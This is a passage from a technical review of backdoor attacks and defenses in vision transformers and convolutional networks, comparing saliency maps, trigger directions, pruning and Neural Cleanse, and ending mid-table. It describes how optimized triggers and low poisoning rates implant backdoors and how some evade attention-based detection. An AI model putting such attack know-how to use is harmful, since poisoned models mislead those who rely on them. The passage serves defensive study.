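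The attack was also much weaker on ResNet-50 than on ViT-Base. Many of its successes on ResNet-50 may have been images close to the boundary between two classes, where even a small change could alter the prediction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because blocking the brightest region barely helped VGG16, where the attack succeeded about as often as on ViT-Base, but worked well on PatchConvNet, where it succeeded about as often as on ResNet-50. PatchConvNet is mostly convolutional but ends in an attention layer, so the way a model turns its final features into a prediction may affect how well a map shows where the trigger is.

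### Convolutional networks whose maps find the trigger

Researchers had used saliency maps to locate triggers in convolutional networks years earlier. Chou and colleagues tested a VGG-16 face recognition network and a backdoored traffic sign detector from Gu and colleagues. An attacker had implanted a trojan trigger in the face recognition network by modifying it after training. The detector's trigger was a yellow flower on a stop sign.

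SentiNet cuts out the region of an image where the Grad-CAM map reaches at least 15% of its maximum brightness and pastes it onto other photographs. If many of them now receive the same prediction, the region is probably malicious. The method flagged 365 of 368 successful attacks on the face network and 114 of 134 on the traffic sign detector. The maps must therefore have usually highlighted the trigger, because a region without it would rarely change the predictions for other photographs.

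In the face network, the region highlighted by the map could include the person's face as well as the trigger, so Chou and colleagues subtracted the maps of other likely classes. They attribute the weaker result on traffic signs to a coarser map, with 12 by 12 cells instead of 16 by 16. ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid is even coarser.

*Februus* (2019) also used Grad-CAM with convolutional networks to find triggers, then removed them from the image. It tested an attack that adds noise to the image to mislead the map. Noise strong enough to mislead the map also stopped the trigger from working, so the attack failed. Chou and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with adversarial patches. The fainter they made a patch in the Grad-CAM map, the less often it fooled the network. In these experiments, at least, a region's brightness in the map was closely tied to its effect on the network's output.

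*SoK* (2023), a later systematic comparison of backdoor triggers, tested clean models as well as backdoored ones on triggered images, a control that most work on transformers lacks. Adding the trigger left the maps of the clean ResNet and VGG unchanged but shifted those of the backdoored versions toward the trigger. GoogLeNet showed a similar pattern, though less clearly. In AlexNet, which had learned the backdoor poorly, the map instead spread over the whole image.

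Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps had worked on convolutional networks with BadNets triggers. Their finding that the maps locate triggers in transformers but not in convolutional networks therefore applies only to a trigger that was absent from the training images and to networks whose convolutional layers could not adapt to it. When those layers can adapt, some of their units may become trigger detectors. Gu and colleagues found such units in the last convolutional layer of their traffic sign detector, and Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer.

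### What frozen layers rule out

Freezing the layers before the classifier also limits what the experiment can reveal about attention. Let f(x) be the features that the frozen transformer computes for a triggered image x. The target class's score and its gradient with respect to an attention weight α are

y_t = w_t · f(x) + b_t

∂y_t/∂α = w_t · ∂f/∂α

Poisoning changed w_t and b_t but not α, f(x) or ∂f/∂α. Plain attention rollout would therefore give the same map for the clean and backdoored models, and any difference in GradRollout has to come from w_t. ResNet-50's feature maps were also the same as the clean network's, so only the weights that Grad-CAM applies to them could change.

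Only the final linear layer of ViT-Base changed, so the backdoor was in that layer, and the bright spot can't show that the model learned to attend to the trigger. The pretrained transformer still passed enough information about the unfamiliar square to the class token for a linear classifier to use, and GradRollout could trace that information back to the square. This fits the ViT-Small result, where replacing attention with fixed mixing made the frozen features less useful to the attacker.

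The two parts of the map would be easy to separate. Plain rollout on the same triggered images would show whether the clean transformer already attended strongly to the square. GradRollout with the clean model's weights for the target class would show how much of the bright spot depends on poisoning.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, provide direct evidence that attention can shift without any change to the attention layers. One of the attacks they studied, TrojViT, optimizes a trigger that covers several image patches and puts the backdoor in the classification head, leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged. A detector that examines only attention weights still flagged 90.8% of triggered images, with a false alarm rate of 5.9%. Huang and colleagues compare the trigger to an adversarial example because its pattern alone can disturb the attention of an unmodified model.

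An ordinary square might not have this effect, since nobody optimized it against the model. But given the TrojViT result, unusual attention on a triggered image is not by itself a sign that training altered the attention layers. To conclude that, one would need to compare it with the clean model's attention on the same image.

### Triggers that work without drawing attention

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning could change the attention layers. They averaged DeiT-T's attention maps over all layers. A white square that filled one image patch clearly raised the attention on that patch. A square that did not line up with the patch grid had little visible effect, as did a picture blended into the image. Yuan and colleagues think this shift in attention is why aligned triggers worked best on transformers.

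On DeiT-T, the misaligned square and the stronger of the two blended triggers had success rates only about five percentage points below the aligned square's. A backdoor can therefore succeed without a visible shift in attention, though such a shift accompanied the aligned square, the most successful of the three.

The faint response to the misaligned square also fits the earlier softmax example, in which a square split among four tokens lost most of its attention. Four slightly brighter patches are easy to miss on a map, but the model can still combine information from them, either through their value vectors or in later layers.

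Averaging over heads can hide much larger effects in individual heads. If one of ViT-Base's 144 heads gave the trigger token 94% of its weight and the others gave it 0.5%, the average would be only about 1.2%. Huang and colleagues report that blended triggers affect some heads much more than others. However, they tested an optimized blended trigger, which may disturb attention more than the Hello Kitty picture did.

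*PASTA* presents the clearest case of a backdoor that leaves the attention map nearly unchanged. Its attack succeeded between 98.7% and 99.99% of the time on four datasets, while rollout maps of clean and triggered images looked almost the same. The paper also measured the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The table compares its attack with three others on ViT-Base, which all succeeded at least 92% of the time.

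| Change in the attention map | Ten ImageNet classes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASTA | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Warping | 2.04 | 1.28 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| BadNets, 16-pixel trigger | 3.25 | 2.69 | 0.62 | 10.93 |
| BadViT | 3.74 | 8.89 | 22.53 | 14.42 |

The attacker in *PASTA* controls training and penalizes changes in attention, so its result shows only that such a backdoor is possible. The trigger is also faint, with a norm of about 2 on ImageNet compared with 39 for BadNets, and would probably disturb attention less in any model. On CIFAR-10, the plain BadNets trigger worked 99.7% of the time and changed the map even less than PASTA's did, which is more surprising because nothing in its training discouraged a shift in attention. On CIFAR-100, a BadNets trigger with less than half the norm changed the map 17 times as much.

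The size of the change is also a weak indicator of how many locations a trigger works in. On the ten ImageNet classes, BadNets and BadViT changed the map by similar amounts, but BadViT's trigger worked in every location, while the BadNets trigger worked almost only in the location used in training.

According to *PASTA*, it is unclear how the transformer picks up a trigger that barely changes its attention. Value vectors are an obvious candidate, because attention rollout ignores them. For example, if the trigger token has 5% of the attention and its value vector favors the target class by 40 points, it adds 2 points to that class's lead. If the other tokens have 95% of the attention and favor the correct class by an average of 1 point, they subtract only 0.95. Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial patches worked mainly through the values.

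There is some indirect evidence that a gradient-weighted map can reveal such a trigger even when plain rollout does not. When *PASTA* applied the blocking defense of Subramanya and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 57.4% on the ten ImageNet classes, which suggests that the defense often found the trigger. On all of ImageNet, however, the rate fell only from 99.6% to 96.5%.

### Bright spots in the background

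An attention map can also have bright spots unrelated to a trigger. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found tokens with unusually large norms in several kinds of vision transformer, mostly in background areas with little information. The models used these tokens for internal computations. In attention maps, they appear as isolated bright patches, for example on a wall or in the sky.

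Such a token no longer represents its own part of the image well. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which retests the original claims on other architectures, summarizes them as follows: the outliers make up roughly the top 2% of tokens by norm, hold little local but much global information, and become prominent in models with more than about 300 million parameters. ViT-Base and DeiT-T are far smaller, so the problem may be minor in most of the backdoor experiments described here, but it deserves more attention in large image encoders.

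These tokens could lead someone inspecting a suspicious image to mistake a bright background patch for a trigger. They could also make a real trigger look dimmer, because attention weights add up to 1 and a few background tokens have a large share of the total.

A plain white square might also attract attention without a backdoor. When aligned with the patch grid, it fills an image patch with a single color, so the patch contains little information. If a transformer used that patch's token for internal computations, the token would attract attention even in a clean model. This could account for part of the bright spot that Yuan and colleagues observed, although DeiT-T may be too small for the effect. Testing a clean DeiT-T on the same image would settle the question.

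Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by training transformers with registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image and take over the internal computations. This made the attention maps smoother, but it is little help with an existing backdoored model, because retraining could alter the backdoor. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a more practical method, which traces the large norms to particular neurons and edits their activations while the model runs, without retraining. A researcher could apply this to a backdoored transformer before drawing its maps, but would then have to remeasure the attack success rate, in case the same neurons also help the trigger work.

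## Interventions inside backdoored models

An attention map can show that a trigger attracts attention, but not that this attention causes the wrong prediction. The *PASTA* attack caused wrong predictions while leaving the map nearly unchanged. To establish a cause, a researcher has to change only one thing inside the model and see whether the prediction changes. If removing an internal signal while the model processes triggered images restores the correct class, the backdoor depends on that signal. If adding the signal while the model processes clean images produces the target class, the signal is enough to activate the backdoor.

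### A trigger direction in a vision transformer

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues ran both tests in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They used ViT-Base models from BackdoorBench, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Some triggers were the same in every image: a BadNets patch, a blended picture and a TrojanNN patch (optimized to activate chosen neurons). Others changed the pixels differently in each image: warping, Input-Aware triggers, BPP (which coarsens the image's colors) and SSBA (the faint trigger that Lee and colleagues call ISSBA).

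The method needs pairs of images, each consisting of a clean image x and the same image with the trigger, x_t. If h_l(x) is the vector of activations after layer l, the trigger direction is the average difference over n pairs:

r_l = (1/n) Σ [h_l(x_t) − h_l(x)]

Averaging cancels most of the variation between photographs and keeps the change that the trigger causes every time. Karayalçin and colleagues computed one version from the class token alone, which has 768 numbers, and another from all 197 tokens joined, which has 151,296. Computing either version requires knowing the trigger, so this is a way to study backdoors rather than a practical defense.

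They first intervened on activations, adding r_l to those of clean images or subtracting it from those of triggered images before the remaining layers ran as usual. They also edited the weights. Each layer of a transformer adds the output of some matrix W to the token vectors. If r̂ is the trigger direction scaled to length 1, the replacement

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

can no longer add anything along r̂. In two dimensions with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 0), while (4, −3), which is perpendicular to r̂, would stay the same. They made this change in the patch embedding and in the output matrices of all attention layers and per-token networks.

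The table gives averages over the 33 models in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. In the two middle rows, attack success is the share of clean images that the added direction sent to the target class.

| Intervention | Attack success | Triggered images classified correctly | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.7% | 2.1% | 82.8% |
| Direction added or subtracted, class token | 67.6% | 21.3% | Not applicable |
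| Direction added or subtracted, all tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% | Not applicable |
| Direction removed from the weights | 6.7% | 64.7% | 82.0% |

Adding one fixed vector to all tokens activated the backdoor almost as reliably as the trigger did. Removing one direction from the weights reduced attack success to below 5% for every attack except the blended picture on CIFAR-100, where it was still 54% for one model. This is good evidence that the backdoor usually depends on a single direction. Triggered images remained harder to classify than clean ones, partly because the trigger damages the image.

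Clean accuracy is a poor check on side effects here. The target class makes up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test set, so a model could lose the ability to recognize that class with little change in clean accuracy. In one TrojanNN model, the edit reduced accuracy on genuine target-class images from 90% to zero, while clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%. In a model with a warping trigger, accuracy on these images fell from 75% to 14%.

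In these cases, the edit removed much of what the model used to recognize the target class, along with the backdoor. The trigger direction can include this information because a triggered image and its clean counterpart also differ in their predicted class, especially in later layers. The edit separated the backdoor from the class much more cleanly on Tiny ImageNet, where it reduced the success of a TrojanNN attack from 99.8% to 0.8%, and the model still recognized 88% of target-class images, compared with 92% before.

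### How the direction develops over the layers

For triggers with a fixed pattern, adding the all-token direction works from the earliest layers. The map from image patch to token is linear, so adding the average difference just after this map has nearly the same effect as adding an average version of the trigger to the image. A high success rate in these layers therefore mostly confirms that the trigger works.

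A warp is an image-dependent trigger that changes different pixels in every photograph, so no single vector can reproduce all those changes in the first layers. In DeiT-S and Swin-S, the all-token direction for warping began to work only a few layers in. By then, the models had evidently turned many different pixel changes into a similar internal signal.

The class-token direction has little effect in the early layers, but its success rate rises sharply within two or three layers. For SSBA, the rise began around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues found that SSBA, BPP and warping reached the class token in earlier layers than fixed-pattern triggers did. In DeiT-S, the class-token direction for a BadNets patch worked only in the last few layers, while the direction for warping worked from around the middle layers onward.

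They suggest that each token can detect a faint distortion on its own, whereas a fixed pattern requires detectors tied to particular positions. The late arrival of the BadNets patch also fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that the class token changes mainly in the second half of the network. But the blended picture also arrived late, even though it covers every token. The difference in these experiments is therefore between fixed patterns and image-dependent distortions, not simply between patch triggers and spread triggers.

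### Adversarial perturbations and the trigger direction

Karayalçin and colleagues also tested whether adversarial perturbations use the backdoor. They altered each image in small steps to change the model's prediction to any other class, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the class token and the trigger direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

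In models trained at a 10% poisoning rate, the perturbation sent about 41% of clean CIFAR-100 images to the target class for BPP, 8% for BadNets, 4% for warping, and under 1% for TrojanNN and the blended picture. Among the images that reached the target class, the average similarity to the trigger direction in layer 7 was 0.84 for BPP and 0.72 for warping. It was only 0.08 for BadNets, the same as for BadNets images that ended in other classes.

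Small perturbations can therefore activate a backdoor that responds to faint distortions. They can also make a BadNets model predict the target class, but they seem to do so without activating its backdoor. This is plausible because a change of 8 brightness levels cannot imitate a conspicuous patch.

The perturbation returned roughly 20% to 50% of triggered images to their original class. The table shows how strongly it reversed the trigger direction in such images on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate.

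| Layer | BadNets | TrojanNN | Blended picture | SSBA | BPP | Warping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.64 | −0.56 | −0.73 |
| 8 | −0.16 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.88 | −0.87 | −0.83 |
| 10 | −0.85 | −0.81 | −0.96 | −0.95 | −0.90 | −0.78 |

The reversal appears later for the fixed patterns, especially BadNets. This agrees with the steering results. The high values in layer 10 are less informative on their own, because any image that leaves the target class has to lose its push toward that class. BadNets images that moved to a third class had nearly the same similarity, −0.79.

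### The same kind of direction in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks can have trigger directions too. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) used 100 image pairs to compute the same average difference in two ResNet variants, PreActResNet-18 and PreActResNet-34. They subtracted it from the activations of triggered images at five depths. The table shows how many triggered CIFAR-10 images PreActResNet-18 then classified correctly.

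| Where they subtracted the direction | BadNets | Blended picture | Warping | Input-Aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first convolution | 91.1% | 93.0% | 13.3% | 2.7% |
| After block 1 | 91.7% | 90.2% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| After block 2 | 91.6% | 78.8% | 89.7% | 8.8% |
| After block 3 | 91.3% | 67.6% | 87.4% | 22.4% |
| After block 4 | 78.6% | 50.6% | 60.0% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 91.8% | 93.6% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

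In the ResNet, as in the transformer, a direction for a fixed pattern works from the earliest layers, while one for warping works only after several layers. This order likely reflects how much processing a network needs before it represents different pixel changes similarly. Attention cannot explain it, since a ResNet has none.

The correction for the blended picture becomes less effective in later layers. Ahlers and colleagues think these layers discard details of the original image, so subtracting the trigger's effect no longer recovers the correct class.

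The repair looks more complete in the ResNets. In 10 of the 21 combinations of model, dataset and attack, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy. Subtracting the all-token direction in ViT-Base restored accuracy to only 71% on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 95%. But Ahlers and colleagues report the best of five depths for each attack, whereas Karayalçin and colleagues chose the layer where the effect of steering increased most. The difference may come from how each group chose where to intervene rather than from the architectures.

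Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, ran the opposite test on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. They moved the internal features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along the trigger direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the end. The final linear layer also mapped this direction to a large score for the target class and small scores for the others.

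In a ResNet-18 with a warping backdoor, untargeted adversarial perturbations made the model assign only 1% of CIFAR-10 images to the attacker's target class, compared with about 38% in ViT-Base. This difference is too uncertain to attribute to architecture, because the warping attack worked only 60% of the time on this ResNet and earlier work found that such perturbations do favor the target class in convolutional networks.

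Both architectures can represent a backdoor as a direction, but the comparison is incomplete because nobody appears to have trained a transformer and a ResNet on the same poisoned images and applied the same interventions to both. Following the trigger into the transformer's class token and the ResNet's final average would be especially useful. Fixed patterns reach the class token late, and no equivalent has been measured in a ResNet.

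### Pruning neurons

Pruning defenses are meant to delete the units that carry a backdoor. In a convolutional network, the natural unit is a channel, the output of one filter at every position. Deleting channels that respond only to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found, should barely lower clean accuracy.

Some defenses look for suspicious channels by calculating how strongly each one could respond to a change in its input. Others use batch normalization, which rescales each channel with an average and spread recorded during training. With these statistics, a channel that responds weakly to clean images but very strongly to triggered ones may stand out.

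These methods do not carry over directly to a vision transformer. Its layer normalization rescales each token using that token's own values, so the model stores no averages for a defender to compare with. All layers also read from and add to the same 768-coordinate vector for each token, and a feature can lie along any direction in that space, so the coordinates are not the outputs of separate filters.

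If a trigger direction had equal components in all 768 coordinates, deleting half the coordinates would leave 71% of its length and destroy half of everything else in the vector. Removing the direction would eliminate the trigger signal and leave the other 767 dimensions intact. This is why Karayalçin and colleagues worked with directions rather than single neurons.

Work on clean models gives similar results. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many rarely active features. In every layer, human raters found these features easier to interpret than single neurons. Features scored 94% and neurons 61% on a measure of how well a small set of units accounts for a ViT's class scores.

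In a vision transformer, the closest equivalent of a convolutional channel is a neuron in the fully connected network that processes each token, because the same neuron acts on all tokens. Yuan and colleagues pruned these neurons in a DeiT-T backdoored with their optimized trigger and report that attack success stayed above 85% until they had removed 90% of the neurons. That test used only two pruning levels, 50% and 90%, in varying numbers of layers. In a finer series, with pruning in all 12 layers, attack success collapsed before the 90% level.

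| Neurons pruned in every layer | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 96.7% | 38.4% |
| 75% | 80.6% | 22.0% |
| 77% | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| 80% | 0.15% | 11.0% |

Pruning alone does not work here, because the model loses most of its accuracy before the backdoor fails. Fine-Pruning, the defense being tested, also retrains the model after pruning. With 77% of neurons pruned, 14 epochs of fine-tuning raised clean accuracy to 68.7% and lowered attack success to 0.17%. The defense therefore removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy about three points below the original model's 72.0%.

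Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Fine-Pruning is ineffective against their attack. The lost accuracy and the unstable training, which collapsed two epochs later, are drawbacks, but the results don't support the claim that the backdoor survives the defense. They also can't show that transformers resist pruning better than convolutional networks, because the experiment didn't include a convolutional network.

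### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a defense developed for convolutional networks, searches for a hidden trigger without knowing what it looks like. For each class c, it looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that solve

minimize loss(F(x ∘ (1 − m) + Δ ∘ m), c) + λ‖m‖₁

over many clean images x, where F is the model. The first term rewards a pattern that sends images to class c, and the second keeps the mask small. A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller mask than the others. The anomaly index measures how far the smallest mask lies from the median, relative to the usual spread, and a value above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

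Yuan and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to DeiT-T and ResNet-18, searching 40 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a white square as the trigger, the anomaly index was 2.74 for DeiT-T and 4.63 for ResNet-18. Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors and identified the correct target class. The masks it recovered had total weights of 231 and 244, close to the 256 pixels of the actual square. The lower index for DeiT-T means its target class stood out less, but the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

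The masks also differed in shape. In DeiT-T they followed the outlines of image patches, even for classes without a backdoor, whereas in ResNet-18 the masks for those classes had arbitrary shapes. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to attention between patches, but the patch embedding could be enough to cause it, since all pixels in a patch enter the model through the same token. Kim and colleagues found a first-layer feature in a clean ViT that responded to an L-shaped corner only when the corner was aligned with the patch grid. Running Neural Cleanse on ResMLP, which has patches but no attention, would help separate the two explanations.

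With the optimized trigger, Neural Cleanse still reported a backdoor in DeiT-T, with an anomaly index of 2.56, but identified the wrong target class. The mask for that class had a total weight of 11, compared with 332 for the true target. A single adversarial patch can cause even a clean DeiT to misclassify images, so the search may have found an ordinary weakness that takes a smaller mask to exploit than the backdoor does. Running Neural Cleanse on a clean DeiT-T would help test this explanation.

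The mask for the true target also had the shape of an image patch, but it was in a different part of the image from the trigger used in training. This is less of an error than it seems, because *PASTA* found that the same kind of trigger works almost anywhere in the image on ViT-Base.

Raj, Roy and colleagues compared more architectures in *We must protect the Transformers*, including two hybrids. Compact Transformer applies convolutions before attention, and ConViT is a transformer with a convolution-like design.

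| Anomaly index | 6-layer CNN | ResNet-18 | Compact Transformer | ConViT | ViT | DeiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTSRB | 2.89 | 2.18 | 2.45 | 2.21 | Wrong class | Wrong class |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.17 | 3.09 | 2.75 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 1.31 |

Neural Cleanse failed on both standard transformers, on both datasets. On GTSRB it failed narrowly, as the two competing masks differed in size by about 1% for ViT and 8% for DeiT. The hybrids passed the threshold even though they use attention, so attention alone does not make the method fail.

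Raj and colleagues checked whether the reconstructed trigger activated the same neurons as the real one. Among the 100 most strongly activated neurons, the overlap was 59% in the small CNN and 45% in ResNet-18, but 15% in ViT and 24% in DeiT. The hybrids had overlaps of 14% and 17%, yet Neural Cleanse identified their target classes, so low overlap doesn't explain its failures. If a backdoor in a transformer is a direction in activation space, two patterns could move the activations along it while differing in which neurons they activate most strongly.

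### Single attention heads

None of these interventions shows whether the trigger reaches the class token through a few attention heads or through many. According to Huang and colleagues, all heads converge on the trigger when it is a conspicuous patch. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compared CLIP image encoders fine-tuned on clean and on poisoned images. A BadNets trigger changed the concepts associated with individual heads only in the poisoned model. Both findings are observational, and a head can react to a trigger without affecting the prediction.

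An attacker can build a backdoor into very few attention heads. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) replaces the least useful head in every layer of a transformer with a malicious one. In ViT-Base, that would be 12 of 144 heads. This is weak evidence of where ordinary poisoning puts a backdoor, since the attacker chose the location.

Researchers have intervened on attention heads in backdoored language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced the attention weights of one head at a time with equal weights for all tokens. In the layers most important to the backdoor, this reduced attack success by 38% to 60%. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed groups of heads whose attention shifted when the trigger was present. On movie reviews, removing the most influential group raised accuracy on triggered texts by about 22 points.

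No comparable experiment on a backdoored vision transformer seems to exist. It would be straightforward with paired clean and triggered images. An experimenter could run the model on the triggered image, but give one head the attention weights it had on the clean image, and measure how much the target class's score falls. They could then restore the attention weights and replace the trigger token's value vector instead. A larger drop from the first change would mean that the head's shift in attention matters more, and a larger drop from the second would point to the information the head takes from the trigger token.

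## Attacks designed for patches and attention

Attack designers work in the opposite direction from the interventions above. They first decide what part attention should play in the backdoor, then choose a trigger or edit a model accordingly and test whether the backdoor works. Success shows that the architecture permits that kind of backdoor, but a model trained on ordinary poisoned images may still develop a different kind.

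### How much attention an image patch receives

Attention maps usually show how much weight the class token gives each image patch. The weights that image patches give one another matter too, because a patch that attends to the trigger takes in some of its content and can pass it on. Yuan and colleagues therefore use the average attention that a patch receives. If α_ij is the weight that patch i gives patch j in one layer, and the image has K patches, patch j receives

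A_j = (1/K) Σ_i α_ij

If the class token is left out, the weights that each patch gives out add up to 1, so the K averages also add up to 1. With 196 patches, the typical average is 0.5%. A trigger with a score advantage of 5 for every patch would receive 43%, as in the earlier softmax example. If it had that advantage for only half the patches, its average would be about 22%.

To get a high average, a trigger must attract many patches in many photographs. Such triggers can exist because queries cluster, as Lovisotto and colleagues found. Like attention rollout, the average leaves out the value vectors.

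### Triggers that draw attention

Three attacks optimize the trigger to attract attention, each for an attacker with different access to the model. DBIA, presented by Lv and colleagues in 2021, uses substitute images because the attacker lacks the original training data. TrojViT, by Zheng, Lou and Jiang, alters a small number of parameters in an already trained model. BadViT, by Yuan and colleagues, poisons the training data without changing the training procedure, but the attacker needs to know the pretrained model.

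Three later papers, each presenting its own attack, compared some of these attacks with ordinary triggers. The first column of the table below comes from *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing), the second from *PASTA*, and the third from *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024).

| Attack success rate | DeiT-Base, ImageNet | ViT-Base, ImageNet | DeiT, CIFAR-10 |
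| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBIA | 97.4% | 100% | 98.4% |
| TrojViT | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| BadViT | 99.8% | 99.9% | Not tested |
| BadNets patch | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Warping | 93.8% | 96.7% | 10.1% |

The specialized attacks work, but so does the plain BadNets patch. Wang and colleagues argue that attacks developed for convolutional networks are less effective on transformers, as do Gong and colleagues. The main support in the table is the 10.1% success rate for warping, which is about what chance would produce with ten classes. On the same dataset, however, warping succeeded 99.8% of the time in *PASTA*, and Doan and colleagues measured nearly 100% on DeiT. The low figure therefore probably reflects how Gong and colleagues ran the warping attack, and transformers are vulnerable even to attacks that weren't designed for them.

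BadViT provides the most evidence about architecture because Yuan and colleagues tested it on several designs. It succeeded 100% of the time on three sizes of DeiT and three of LeViT, the hybrid that begins with convolutions and averages its final grid instead of using a class token. It also reached 100% on CaiT, which adds the class token only in the last few layers, and on ConViT, the transformer with a convolution-like design. The attack evidently does not need a class token from the first layer, or any class token at all.

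LeViT's result qualifies the earlier argument that averaging the final cells limits a small trigger. Attention can copy the trigger's content into every cell before LeViT averages them, and averaging then offers little protection. The test was easy for the attacker, though, because Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of ImageNet and did not try a plain square on LeViT. LeViT also lost 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, while the DeiTs' changes ranged from a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 0.7.

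Drawing attention was not enough to produce the target class. When Yuan and colleagues tested clean models on images with the same optimized triggers, the models predicted the target class only 0.01% to 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.1% for an even spread over 1,000 classes. Optimization made the trigger prominent, and training on poisoned images then taught the model to associate it with the target class.

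The association was also partly specific to the pattern. A DeiT-T trained on the full-strength trigger responded to six fainter attention-drawing triggers at most 0.5% of the time. If the model had learned to assign any image with an attention-drawing patch to the target class, some of these triggers should have worked, unless they were too faint to draw much attention. Two models trained on fainter triggers responded to the full-strength one about 95% of the time, while others rarely responded to it.

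A trigger of 4 by 4 pixels, which covers only one sixteenth of an image patch, still succeeded 99.87% of the time. All pixels in a patch feed the same token, so a strong change in a few of them can alter that token. A trigger inside one patch may therefore have much the same advantage as one that fills it, although Yuan and colleagues did not repeat this test with a small white square.

### The optimized trigger and the white square

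Yuan and colleagues compared the optimized trigger with the white square on DeiT-T with ImageNet and found a much clearer difference at poisoning rates below 10% than at 10%.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images (approximate) | Optimized trigger | White square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 128,000 | 100% | 96.3% |
| 4% | 51,000 | 100% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 26,000 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 1% | 13,000 | 100% | 0.02% |
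| 0.2% | 2,600 | 95.3% | 0.02% |

Both triggers were 16 by 16 pixels and filled the same image patch, so neither size nor alignment can explain the difference.

Yuan and colleagues favor attention as the explanation, which is plausible. But the optimized trigger, a colored mosaic, is also much rarer in ordinary photographs than plain white, and this could make it easier to learn, as with the random pattern in *PASTA*. Testing an equally strong but unoptimized square of random noise would distinguish between these explanations.

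A larger effect on the model's features could also account for the gap, whether or not it came from attention. As a rough model, consider only the final linear layer. Suppose the trigger adds a change δ to the feature vector f of a clean image. If p is the probability that the model currently gives the target class, a training step of size η on a poisoned image adds η(1 − p)(f + δ) to that class's weight vector. The trigger's own contribution to the target score then grows by

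η(1 − p)(f · δ + ‖δ‖²)

If δ is unrelated to the features of clean images, the first term averages out over many photographs. The remainder is proportional to ‖δ‖², so a trigger that moves the features twice as far needs about a quarter as many poisoned images. To need a fifth as many, a trigger would have to move them only about 2.2 times as far. This estimate ignores the changes that real fine-tuning makes to earlier layers, but it suggests that a smaller effect than one token receiving nearly all the attention could explain the gap between the two triggers.

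Much of this advantage seems to come from the pretrained model. Triggers that Yuan and colleagues optimized on ImageNet also drew the model's attention on images from CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. After the model was fine-tuned on poisoned images from each dataset, the attack again succeeded 100% of the time. The patterns therefore exploit something in the pretrained weights that does not depend on ImageNet's classes.

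### The missing convolutional control

The estimate above applies equally to a ResNet, whose last layer is also linear. A trigger optimized to produce large activations before the final average might therefore reduce the number of poisoned images needed to backdoor a ResNet, just as an attention-drawing trigger does for DeiT-T. The reduction would have to be smaller in a convolutional network to support the conclusion that attention makes transformers unusually easy to attack in this way.

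Yuan and colleagues did not test optimized triggers on convolutional networks. They attacked ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 using only white squares and blended pictures. They describe one set of BadViT results as covering CNNs, but every model in it uses attention. *PASTA* has the same gap, since it tested optimized patterns on transformers but only random ones on convolutional networks.

Optimized triggers such as TrojanNN do work on convolutional networks, including the face recognition network on which Chou and colleagues tested their detector. LIRA, a general attack that learns its trigger without regard to patches or attention, succeeded 100% of the time on ViT-Base on all four datasets in *PASTA*, which suggests that optimizing for attention is unnecessary in a transformer. But LIRA changes the whole image, so this result does not show how well a small patch would work without the attention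 objective.

The comparison of poisoning rates proposed earlier, between DeiT-small and a matched ResNet-50, could supply this control if it included triggers of equal size and strength, each optimized for its own architecture. If optimizing the trigger reduced the required poisoning rate fivefold in DeiT-small but barely changed it in ResNet-50, that would be good evidence of a weakness in attention. If it reduced both rates by similar factors, BadViT's advantage would come from optimization in general.

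### Backdoors that change attention very little

Wang and colleagues measured how much each trigger changed the attention map of a backdoored DeiT-Base. They subtracted the clean image's map from the triggered image's map, added up the absolute differences over all patches, and averaged the sums over many images. *PASTA* uses the same measure for ViT-Base but reports values on a different scale, so the table also gives each attack's change relative to the change caused by the BadNets patch.

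| Change in the attention map, ImageNet | DeiT-Base, total | DeiT-Base, relative | ViT-Base, relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warping | 0.011 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
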